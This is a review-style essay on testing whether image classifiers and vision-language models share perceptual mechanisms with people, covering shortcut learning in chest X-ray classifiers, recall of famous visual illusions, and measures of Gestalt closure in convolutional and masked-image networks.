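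Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still call serial and parallel systems "shockingly hard to tell apart", but they list experimental designs that have distinguished them. They warn that researchers have often confused the order of processing with other properties, such as capacity and the rule for when to stop. The rising line in Sternberg's experiment showed that capacity was limited, but researchers read it as evidence about order. The same caution applies to the extra rounds of processing that Linsley and colleagues' network needed for longer paths.

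### How much a passed test is worth

Passing a test can be evidence that a network uses a particular mechanism without proving that it does. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the network would be to pass if it used a different mechanism.

Suppose that a network either joins up contours or relies on a local cue, and that before testing both possibilities seem equally likely. A network that joins up contours would pass a closed-outline test with probability 0.95, and one that relies on the cue would pass with probability 0.90. All these numbers are invented. If the network passes, the probability that it joins up contours is

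(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The pass has raised the probability by about one percentage point, although the network did exactly what the contour hypothesis predicted.

Now add a control test on images from which the experimenter has removed the local cue. A network that joins up contours passes it with probability 0.90, and one that relies on the cue with probability 0.05. If the network passes both tests, and the two results are independent once the mechanism is fixed, the probability becomes

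(0.5 × 0.95 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.95.

The control is slightly harder for a contour-joining network than the original test, but passing it provides far more evidence because the rival would almost certainly have failed. The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* describes a 2023 article in which Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues call for tests of this kind. They think there is remarkably weak evidence that deep networks recognise objects as people do, and they want researchers to test the claim severely, with experiments it would probably fail if it were false.

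The calculation covers only the mechanisms that the researcher has listed. Suppose there is a third, a cue that takes up a larger part of the image and is still present in the control images. A network using this cue would pass the first test with probability 0.90 and the control with probability 0.85. If all three mechanisms were initially equally likely, the same two passes would give contour integration a probability of only 0.51. Similarly, ResNet-50 passed the control for closed outlines that BagNet failed, but it may have used a larger cue.

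### Parsimony and shared pressures

Since nobody can list every rival, researchers often dismiss some of them on general grounds, such as parsimony, the preference for simpler explanations. Parsimony works well against the machine with a counter, because nothing in the evidence suggests a counter, but it is less helpful when both candidates are reasonable. Townsend notes that parsimony is hard to measure and depends a good deal on the theorist. For example, serial search may look like the simpler explanation of a rising line, but after practice, people's search can come close to parallel processing with unlimited capacity. Townsend thinks it is then simpler to suppose that people were searching in parallel all along and practice increased their capacity than that they switched from one kind of system to another, though other researchers disagreed.

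A further complication is that a procedure that is simple to describe may be hard for an image classifier to learn. "Follow the line and see whether it closes" is a short instruction, but a convolutional network has to combine information over many layers to carry it out. BagNet used short line ends, which take longer to explain but fit inside a single patch.

Another reason to expect similar mechanisms is that people and classifiers face similar problems. Both have to recognise objects from patterns of light, and if there are only a few good ways to do this, evolution and training might arrive at the same one. Anderson considered a version of this argument for the human mind. He noted that the programming language INTERLISP had added special formats for grids and strings of text to its basic lists. Lists could hold the same information, but processing it took much more work. He thought evolution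 would similarly have favoured separate formats for visual, verbal and abstract information. But a single format with one set of laws would be more parsimonious, so his criteria of efficiency and parsimony gave opposite answers.

Anderson also warned that nobody can say whether a representation is efficient without knowing which processes will use it. This weakens the argument from shared pressures, because brains and classifiers have different parts, and different procedures may be efficient for each. The pressures also differ somewhat. Training rewards a classifier for labelling its training images correctly, whatever cue it uses. People also use their eyes to reach for things and find their way around, and a cue that works for labelling may not help with those tasks.

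Guest and Martin borrow a comparison from the philosopher John Norton. We can infer the melting point of a chemical element from one sample because an element is uniform, but we cannot do the same for wax because different waxes contain different substances. Similarly, we can infer a shared mechanism from a shared problem only if we know that systems facing the same problem arrive at the same procedure.

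In the closed-outline study, BagNet and ResNet-50 learned the same task in different ways, which suggests that a task does not determine how a network solves it. BagNet's small patches limited what it could learn, so two networks of the same design might well end up more alike, but people and classifiers differ in both design and experience.

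## What is shortcut learning, and who decides what counts as a shortcut?

BagNet classified most of the outlines correctly by using a cue that Funke and colleagues had overlooked. Psychologists have worried about such cues since the early twentieth century, when a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his trainer, who gave the answers away through small, unconscious movements. Hans did well as long as he could see someone who knew the answer, so Pfungst had to change those conditions to find out how the horse did it.

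In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many similar failures of neural networks under the term "shortcut learning". They compared these failures to an anecdote from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to distinguish subtle differences in colour on the walls of a maze. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour vision disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

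### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. A decision rule is the relation between input and output, which here means the category the network assigns to each image. The definition therefore covers which categories the network assigns, but not how it computes them. Researchers also use "shortcut" for the cue that such a rule depends on.

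For illustration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The possible decision rules form four sets, each inside the one before:

1. All rules, including useless ones. Answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel doesn't work, because both shapes are white.
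2. Rules that fit the training pictures. One could simply memorise them, which would not help with new pictures.
3. Rules that also pass a test on new pictures from the same source. A network can pass by using the shape, the number of white pixels or the location.
4. Rules that also work as intended under changed conditions. If the shapes can have any size and appear anywhere, only the rule based on shape still works.

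Shortcuts are the rules that belong to the third set but not the fourth. The network had learned one of these, classifying by location. It did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended solution. The network's design mattered too, because each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut.

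Testing on new pictures from the same source cannot distinguish between the rules in the third set, however many pictures are used. A generalisation test can, but only if it changes something that some of the rules depend on and others don't. If the experimenter randomises the shapes' sizes but not their positions, the pixel-counting rule fails but the location rule still passes.

Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result, adapting a principle that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903. This is a sensible default, but a cue in the images counts as an adequate explanation only after someone shows that the network uses it. ResNet-50, for example, hardly depended on the short line ends that BagNet used.

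### Why training finds shortcuts

Any cue that predicts the labels can reduce a network's errors in training, but networks don't simply pick the most predictive one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it.

They generated artificial data in which each example belongs to class *y* = +1 or *y* = −1 and has two cues, a core cue *z*_c and a shortcut cue *z*_s. The predictivity of a cue is the probability that its sign matches the class. It was 0.9 for the core cue and never higher than that for the shortcut cue. The network did not receive the cues directly. Its input was a list of 100 numbers,

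*x* = α_s *w*_s *z*_s + α_c *w*_c *z*_c,

where *w*_s and *w*_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut cue account for more of the variation in the input, and so makes it more available, without changing how often it is right.

A perfect statistician would also use the shortcut cue to some extent. If its predictivity is 0.85 and the two cues vary together as they did in these data, the best possible rule gives it about 40% as much weight as the core cue. That rule is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core cue alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured only the excess:

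shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best rule,

where reliance is how closely the answers follow the shortcut cue minus how closely they follow the core cue.

When the cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut cue was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Networks whose units only multiply and add had little bias, but a single layer of units that replace negative values with zero was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference between the two kinds of network mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions.

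They found the same preference in images of a circle and a square, where the cues were the shapes' colours. When the circle was large enough, a ResNet-18 favoured its colour even though the square's colour was more predictive. This might help explain why classifiers often use the background of a photograph, which tends to fill more of the picture than the object does.

The way networks are trained helps explain this bias. A cue that accounts for large differences in the input has a large effect on the output, so the network learns it early. Once the network gets most examples right, few errors remain to push it towards a second cue. Geirhos and colleagues say that the usual measure of error tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

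The bias also increased when Hermann and colleagues made the core cue harder to extract by passing it through extra layers of computation before it reached the network. This seems the closest parallel to perceptual tests, because a network needs more steps to work out closure than to work out a small local cue.

### X-rays from the wrong source

In 2020 several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made the task too easy. Many of the networks were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

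DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. They built a second from Spanish collections, in which the positive and negative images at least came from the same region. They then trained convolutional networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

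The networks of DeGrave and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the sources they had trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. They lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and about 60% in the other. Training on the Spanish data, which had seemed safer, did not prevent the drop.

The drop does not by itself show that the networks used shortcuts. Published X-rays may show clearer signs of illness than X-rays of everyone who tested positive, so the second task could have been harder. To check, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. They also mapped which pixels influenced the networks' answers most. These were sometimes in the lungs, but often at the edges of the image or on the small markers that label the patient's left or right side,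 and the style of these markers differed between sources.

Their most direct evidence came from swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability that the patient in the negative image had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, only about four raised it more. The rest of the image stayed the same, so the marker affected the answer.

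Testing on outside images can also miss a shortcut if it works in both datasets. Networks could recognise the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient in both datasets, and differences in patient positioning also carried over. DeGrave and colleagues therefore suspected that such cues accounted for part of the remaining performance on outside images. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

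Later datasets vary in quality. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one specific shortcut. In its tests, image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This rules out two known shortcuts in the curated datasets, but not others.

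The problem also extends beyond COVID-19 and hastily assembled data. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a system for producing altered versions of real chest X-rays. Tests with these images indicated that leading networks trained to diagnose several conditions at once may use shortcuts, possibly by treating one condition as a sign of another because the two tend to occur together. Training on both real and altered images reduced the use of shortcuts and improved diagnosis of every condition tested, including on two outside datasets. This improvement suggests that the shortcuts had been reducing the networks' accuracy.

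### Intended by whom?

Calling a strategy a "shortcut" presupposes an intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder". They also think the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down. Shape is obviously the intended way to tell stars from moons, but other cases are less clear. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass is real evidence that an animal is a cow, even though a network that depends on it will misclassify a cow on a beach.

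People use context too. They recognise objects faster in the expected surroundings, although Geirhos and colleagues note that people cope much better than networks when the context is missing. The difference may be in how much weight the cue gets, and the calculation with two cues showed that the right weight is not always zero.

DeGrave made a similar concession in an Allen School (2021) news article about his team's work. He described a system that recognises from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. This shortcut "is not wrong per se", he said, but doctors would not expect it and could not see it happening. A doctor who already knows the patient's age might count age twice.

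In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut is the cue that is more available and less predictive, a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The COVID-19 markers would hardly count as shortcuts under this definition. If all the positive images come from one source, a sign of the source predicts the labels at least as well as any sign of the disease, and the statistically best classifier for those images would use it.

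Causal definitions handle the markers better. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcuts as relying on correlations or confounding factors that predict the label in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. A marker's style has no causal relation to a virus. Chest drains are a harder case, because doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung, and so the disease does cause the drain to be there. Researchers still treat the drain as a typical shortcut because it appears only after someone has made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier network that reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them.

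This suggests that it is better to tie the label "shortcut" to stated conditions of use. A cue is a shortcut for a given purpose if it gives right answers on the training and test images but fails in the situations where the classifier has to work. A drain is a shortcut in an emergency department that wants to find untreated cases, but useful evidence for a researcher searching an archive for past cases.

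The stated purpose matters even if the classifier never leaves the hospitals it was trained in. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems. Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate of their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861. The hospital system predicts pneumonia in the pooled data as long as the rates differ, but it cannot help a doctor decide which of her own patients has pneumonia.

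Someone still has to choose the conditions, and people with different purposes will choose differently. Stating the conditions lets others dispute the choice and test the classifier against it. Some researchers now give part of the decision to a language model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a program extracts features from a network's activity on chest X-rays and keeps the 120 that best separate images with and without pneumothorax. A language model then scores how spurious each feature is. In one version, the researchers ask it whether the feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line, so they have already decided what the shortcut is. In the other, they ask only whether the feature marks a cue "that is not itself evidence" of pneumothorax. A drain is evidence of pneumothorax in the ordinary sense, so the language model has to assume what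 the classifier is for, which the question doesn't state.

For inferences about mechanism, whether people use a cue matters more than whether it counts as a shortcut. A network could use a cue that works under every condition anyone cares about but that people ignore. No generalisation test would identify this cue as a shortcut, but it would still be wrong to infer that people use the same mechanism. A network could also share a simple cue with people, in which case its failures would be evidence of similarity. Even establishing that a network uses a shortcut does not show how it does so. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging, where it describes the behaviour as well documented and the mechanism as unknown.

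### Recognising the test

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, can also pass a perceptual test by recognising a famous illusion and giving the answer that usually goes with it. Their training data contain these illusions, along with text that explains what people see in them.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested for this by altering ten well-known illusions so that they were no longer illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. In Ullman's version, the lines really do differ greatly in length. He showed the originals, the altered versions and simple control images to eight models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini recognised the originals as illusions, but they also treated most of the altered figures as illusions. The other five models did poorly on all three kinds of image.

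When the prompt began by calling the picture a visual illusion, the three leading models treated all or nearly all of the altered figures as illusions. That prompt was misleading, so their mistakes with the neutral prompt are better evidence for Ullman's conclusion that the models were probably matching pictures to similar ones in their training data rather than making the perceptual errors people make.

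Those models dated from 2024. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two current ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning. Watanabe, who led the 2018 study of the rotating snakes, made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some showed the illusion, some reversed the elements that cause it, and some were controls without those elements. The models gave 460,800 answers to questions that ranged from "Which line looks longer?" to "Which line is actually longer?"

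When asked about the physical facts, the models rarely gave the illusory answer. The highest rate was 13%, for Haiku without reasoning, and Sonnet's was below 1%. When asked about appearance, the models gave illusory answers again, even if the prompt had just stated the truth.

For illusions in which the answer names a side or direction, Watanabe calculated

*D* = illusory answers / (illusory answers + opposite answers).

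A model that always answers "top", or gives a fixed answer whenever it recognises the figure, gets a *D* of about 0.5, because the reversed drawings swap the illusory side. After being told the truth, Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.85 on average and Haiku without reasoning scored 0.55. The drawing itself influenced the answers of Sonnet with reasoning in 16 of the 25 illusions, and those of Haiku without reasoning in 6.

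The models still often recognised the figure. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect, the models still reported a triangle 90 to 100% of the time. They also reported movement or shimmering in two patterns famous for seeming to move, even after Watanabe had removed the features responsible. In a preliminary check, summaries of the models' reasoning before they responded included the name of the illusion and its typical answer.

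Sonnet with reasoning seems to have used both routes on the rotating snakes. Its answers described the rings as rotating even in the control drawings, which look still to people. But for the illusion, its answers almost always gave the direction predicted from the drawing (*D* = 0.99).

The models also correctly identified the larger or lighter item in 77 to 100% of cases when control drawings contained a real difference of 10%. Ullman's altered figures kept the misleading fins, but Watanabe's controls left such elements out, so this result does not show that newer models have overcome the weakness Ullman found.

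The reversed drawings rule out a fixed answer to each figure, but not a more flexible kind of recall. Many texts explain that a line between arrowheads looks shorter than one with outward-spreading fins. A model could find the arrowheads and apply that description, and its answer would then change when the fins changed places. Telling the model the true lengths would not change its answer either, because people still see the illusion when they know the truth. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish learned descriptions of appearance from something more like perception. The study also had no human participants and covered models from only one developer.

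A test that measured the strength of an illusion would be harder to pass by recall. In people, the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with the angle and length of the fins, and experimenters measure it by lengthening one line until the two look equal. Watanabe's drawing program can already vary the fins, so researchers could measure the illusion in people and models using the same images.

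## Do networks that were never taught Gestalt figures group them as people do?

The vision-language models in Watanabe's study could have learned about the Kanizsa triangle from text, but a classifier trained only on labelled photographs could not. If such a classifier completes a figure of this kind, the tendency must come from the photographs or from the network's design. Gestalt psychologists traditionally considered the laws of grouping innate, and a classifier that learned them from photographs would be a reason to doubt this. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary classifiers group at all, largely because they have measured it differently.

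### Noise on an edge that isn't there

Four notched discs can make people see a rectangle whose sides are mostly missing, and the direction of the notches determines whether it looks fat or thin. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, tested whether AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, handles such figures as people do. They replaced its output layer with a single unit that classifies rectangles as fat or thin, and trained only the weights leading into this unit, using rectangles with complete outlines. The network then classified both the outlined and the illusory rectangles with very high accuracy.

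The notches alone distinguish fat figures from thin ones, so this accuracy is not evidence of completion. Baker and colleagues therefore used the classification image method, which finds the parts of a picture that influence an observer's answers. The experimenter adds random light and dark noise to the picture, records the answer, and repeats this many times. Subtracting the average noise on "thin" trials from the average noise on "fat" trials gives a map in which pixels that push the observer towards one answer stand out and the rest are near zero.

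For people, the map shows the illusory sides. Noise along those sides changes their answers, although the picture has no edges there. For AlexNet, Baker and colleagues found no sign that pixels along the illusory sides had any influence, and they concluded that deep convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours.

Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, considered this conclusion too strong. A noise map shows which parts of the image affect the answer, but a completed edge might exist only in the network's internal activity, in a form unlike a picture. They cited evidence that human completion is not picture-like either, including experiments in which people seemed to fill in missing parts at a more abstract level. In recordings from monkeys, cells in the first visual area of the cortex did not respond to illusory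 contours, but cells in later areas did.

People and AlexNet still differ despite the objection. Whatever form completion takes in people, it makes their answers depend on pixels along the missing sides, and AlexNet's answers showed no such dependence. Kim and colleagues accept that this difference needs explaining, and suggest that a network might need edge detectors at its input, or feedback connections, to reproduce the human result.

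### Comparing internal activity

Kim and colleagues used triangles instead of notched discs. Some triangles were complete, and others lacked the middle of each side, which left three aligned corners. Rotating each of these corners in place gave a disordered figure. The visible edges extended 3 to 29 pixels from each corner, so 95% to 50% of each side was missing.

The researchers showed these figures to Inception, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer as a list of 2,048 numbers, *f*. For each set of three figures they calculated

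*C* = *s*(*f*(aligned), *f*(complete)) − *s*(*f*(disordered), *f*(complete)).

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two lists,

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (|*x*| |*y*|),

which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions. If activities are never negative, it is 0 when no unit is active in both.

Suppose a layer had only two units, with activities (4, 3) for the complete triangle, (3, 4) for the aligned corners and (0, 5) for the disordered ones. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity between aligned and complete is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and between disordered and complete it is (0 × 4 + 5 × 3) / 25 = 0.60. *C* is therefore 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. Doubling all the activities for one figure would not change *C*, because cosine similarity does not depend on their overall strength.

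Kim and colleagues averaged *C* over 768 sets. In each set, the complete triangle differed from the fragments in orientation and position. Otherwise the aligned corners would have shared more pixels with it than the disordered corners did, and that alone could have made *C* positive.

In Inception, *C* rose as the visible edges became longer. To interpret this, Kim and colleagues trained two kinds of small network on the figures themselves. One was trained to separate complete and aligned figures from disordered ones, and its *C* also rose with edge length. The other was trained only to classify the background as black or white, and its *C* stayed at zero. They took the rising curve as the signature of closure, which in people also strengthens gradually as the gaps get smaller.

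They then changed what Inception learned from:

- After training on white noise sorted into random categories, *C* was zero at every edge length.
- Training on photographs with their pixels moved to other places also produced no effect. This keeps the colours but destroys the shapes.
- Training on intact photographs with randomly shuffled labels produced a weaker effect.
- Before any training, the network already showed a weak effect.

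Smaller convolutional networks trained on only three categories showed the same pattern. Networks of similar accuracy that had no convolution, and whose units each took input from the whole image, showed no effect.

Kim and colleagues conclude that closure is a by-product of learning to categorise natural images with a convolutional network, so it need not be innate. The white-noise control had the same design, starting weights and training procedure, so it is strong evidence that photographs contribute. But the untrained network also showed a smaller effect, which fits poorly with the claim that natural images are necessary, unless one counts only the larger effect as closure.

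It is less clear that *C* measures grouping. A high value means that the layer's response to a complete triangle is more similar to its response to aligned corners than to its response to disordered ones. In both the complete and the aligned figures, all three corners open towards a common centre, and a network could detect this arrangement without linking the corners or filling in the gaps. The rise in *C* with edge length fits this explanation equally well, since a corner with edges only 3 pixels long hardly shows which way it points.

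*C* is also only a difference between two similarities. A value of 0.36 could come from similarities of 0.96 and 0.60 or from 0.40 and 0.04, and in the second case the layer would respond quite differently to aligned corners than to a triangle. *C* also doesn't measure whether the similarity affects the network's answers, which the noise maps tested. A network could represent aligned corners much like a triangle and still ignore the pixels between the corners when it answers, so both groups' measurements could be right.

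### Grouping that appears at the last stage

Biscione and Bowers examined more kinds of grouping in 16 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks trained without category labels. In their version of Pomerantz's task, if *D*₁ is the Euclidean distance between a layer's activity for the two images before the uninformative addition and *D*₂ the distance after it, then

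effect = (*D*₂ − *D*₁) / (*D*₂ + *D*₁).

An addition that increases the distance from 4 to 6 has an effect of 0.2. Positive effects are gains, and negative effects are losses.

For dot patterns, the results at the output layer were fairly similar to those for people. All the convolutional networks trained with labels showed gains for proximity and linearity, and half also showed gains for orientation. Proximity generally had the largest effect and orientation the smallest, as in people. Vision transformers showed a consistent gain only for proximity, and three of the four networks trained without labels showed losses.

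The networks were less like people on 17 sets of line figures from Pomerantz's experiments. All the networks trained with labels showed gains on three of the five sets where people gain most from the additions, but only three of these networks also showed gains on the other two. Almost every network showed a gain on at least one of the five sets where the additions slow people down most. Across all 17 sets, no network's effects correlated significantly with those in people, though 17 sets is a small sample for such a test.

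The stage at which the effects appeared is a bigger problem for the idea that these networks group as people do. In most networks, early layers showed hardly any effect, middle layers showed losses, and only the output layer showed gains. Psychologists widely assume that grouping comes before recognition and helps it by organising the scene into candidate objects. Biscione and Bowers cite brain imaging that places configural effects in a region that responds to shape, before the stage of object identification. If a network passes information only forwards, an effect that first appears in its category scores cannot have helped it find the category.

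There are two reasons for caution. First, the output layer is usually also the only fully connected layer, where each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. AlexNet has several such layers and showed gains in the earlier ones too, so the kind of layer may matter as well as the stage, though vision transformers did not show consistent gains in their fully connected layers. Second, the distance covers all the units in a layer, so if only a few responded to the group, the other units could mask their contribution.

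The finding also seems to conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, who found closure in all of the last eleven layers of Inception that they examined, though it was weaker in the earlier ones and slightly weaker in the deepest than in the middle. Biscione and Bowers included Inception among their 16 networks and found no gains before the output. But Kim and colleagues compared fragments with a whole, while Biscione and Bowers measured whether an addition makes two images easier to separate, and a layer could show closure on the first measure without showing a gain on the second.

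The choice of distance measure matters too, because adding the same dot to two images raises their cosine similarity even when a layer responds to each dot independently. Suppose a layer has one independent unit for each of three dot positions. Two images with one dot each produce (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Adding the same third dot to both gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The Euclidean distance is √2 before and after, so the effect is correctly zero. But the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.5, which would count as a loss.

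When Biscione and Bowers repeated their analysis with cosine similarity, the gains became much weaker and some turned into losses. They prefer Euclidean distance because the strength of a network's activity affects its later calculations, and the example is another reason to prefer it. Kim's use of cosine similarity does not have this particular problem, because aligned and disordered figures contain the same amount of line.

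### Different measures, different networks

In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to nine convolutional networks trained on photographs. They first repeated Kim's experiment on a larger canvas, because some disordered corners would have run over the edge of the original images. A cut-off corner might make a disordered figure less like a triangle for reasons unrelated to closure. Inception still showed the effect, so the cut-off corners were not its main cause.

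They then used Kanizsa triangles with the same measure, and squares with the measure from Biscione and Bowers. The table gives the results for figures with gaps in their outlines and figures made of notched discs.

| Network | Triangle with gaps (*C*) | Kanizsa triangle (*C*) | Square with gaps (distance) | Kanizsa square (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clear | Small | Present | Present |
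| EfficientNet B0 | Clear | Small | Present | None |
| Inception V3 | Clear | None | Present | None |
| AlexNet | Small | None | Present | Present |
| ResNet-50 | None | None | Present | Present |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | Clear | Small | None | None |
| ShuffleNet V2 | Clear | Small | Present | None |
| DenseNet-121 | Small | Small | Present | Present |
| MobileNet V3 | None | Small | Present | Present |

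Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed an effect in all four tests. ResNet-50 showed no effect with triangles but one of the largest with squares, and SqueezeNet did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues changed the figure and the measure together, so the results can't show which change caused the difference. Testing both figures with both measures would separate their effects.

The results also suggest that Baker's and Kim's groups disagreed partly because they studied different networks. *C* rose clearly with edge length in Inception, which Kim's group used, but stayed close to zero in AlexNet, which Baker's group used. A noise map of Inception would be a fairer test of Kim's claim than the existing map of AlexNet.

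Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) also tested accuracy in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained new output layers for these nine networks to name complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides, then removed the middle of every side. Accuracy dropped sharply when only 10% of each side was missing, and the researchers concluded that the networks do not show closure on this test. Counting the corners, which were all intact, would have been enough to name the polygons, so the networks must have depended on something that even small gaps disturb. But the output layers' training included no images with gaps, so the failure may be due more to unfamiliar images than to an inability to group, much like ResNet-50's failure with lines of a different width.

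Another test of illusory contours uses gratings, in which two sets of parallel lines end along a common boundary and are offset from each other. People see an edge where the line ends meet. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that turned handwritten digits into such figures. Most of the 109 networks trained on ordinary digits did little better than guessing on these figures.

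The second Zhang team cites physiological evidence that feedback from higher to lower visual areas helps people see illusory contours. A standard classifier has no such feedback, so if it completed a figure, it would have to do so in another way. The team built a network with feedback connections, and it did much better on the gratings. But the design also included new filters and an additional edge-detection task, so the network's overall accuracy does not show how much the feedback contributed.

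### Networks that draw the missing part

Completion is easier to observe in a network that outputs images. A masked-image model learns to fill in hidden parts of images, so an experimenter can cover a gap in a figure and see what the network puts there. These models do not classify images, so their completions are not direct evidence about classifiers.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, examined the internal activity of vision transformers trained in this way. They reduced the activity of certain attention heads to a few numbers for each part of the image and displayed these as colours. The area inside a Kanizsa triangle differed in colour from its surroundings only when the discs lined up. Along a dotted curve, the gaps had much the same colour as the dots. These observations come from individual pictures and selected heads, and with so many heads to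 choose from, a few may match a figure by chance.

Li and colleagues also measured how well networks distinguish a photograph from two scrambled versions that keep its local texture but not its layout. They counted as the network's answer the image that produced activity most different, on average, from the activity produced by the other two. Masked-image models did better than most classifiers, and some did better than people who saw the images for 800 milliseconds. This supports the view that learning to fill in images makes a network sensitive to their layout. However, the same program produced both scrambled images, so traces it left in them could also have set the photograph apart.

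Further training on classification lowered the scores. In vision transformers trained as classifiers from the start, heads in earlier layers separated the images almost perfectly, but those in later layers did worse. Classification training seems to make networks discard information about layout they had already extracted, so findings from masked-image models may not apply to classifiers. Li and colleagues call the link between this test and the Gestalt-like activity correlational.

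*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, tested directly whether distant parts of a figure affect how a model fills a gap. One experiment hid a dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its visible mirror image up or down by as much as 12 pixels, while everything near the hidden dot stayed the same. The dot that the model drew moved with the mirror image, and disrupting the rest of the symmetry made it fainter.

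Another experiment hid one segment of a broken line, kept the two neighbouring segments fixed and rotated five distant ones by up to 90 degrees. When all the segments were aligned, the model drew a fairly coherent line in the gap, and several of the rotations made that line weaker or more blurred. A procedure that used only the area around the gap would have drawn the same thing every time. This is better evidence of long-range influence than a high score or a similarity measure, but the researchers show example layouts and give no averages. Breaking up a distant contour had no simple effect, since the model still drew the missing part when there were many other gaps.

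Li and colleagues then tested whether this behaviour depends on the images a model learns from. They further trained two copies of the same model, one on 100,000 natural photographs and the other on scrambled versions of them. The scrambled images, called texforms, keep much of the texture and some coarse form but contain no recognisable objects. Both copies then filled the gaps in 20 Kanizsa squares with straight, inward-curving or outward-curving sides.

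The main score was boundary F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of the drawn edge pixels that lie within two pixels of the correct edge. Recall, *R*, is the share of the correct edge that has a drawn edge within two pixels. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The copy trained on natural photographs averaged 0.516, and the copy trained on texforms averaged 0.263. The natural copy also placed edges more accurately, an average of 4.1 pixels from the correct position compared with 6.3 for the texform copy, though its completions were still far from perfect. In one example with straight sides, both copies covered the whole correct edge, so texform training weakened completion but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues trained only one copy of each kind, and the variation they report is between figures, not between training runs, so another pair of runs might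 give a somewhat different gap.

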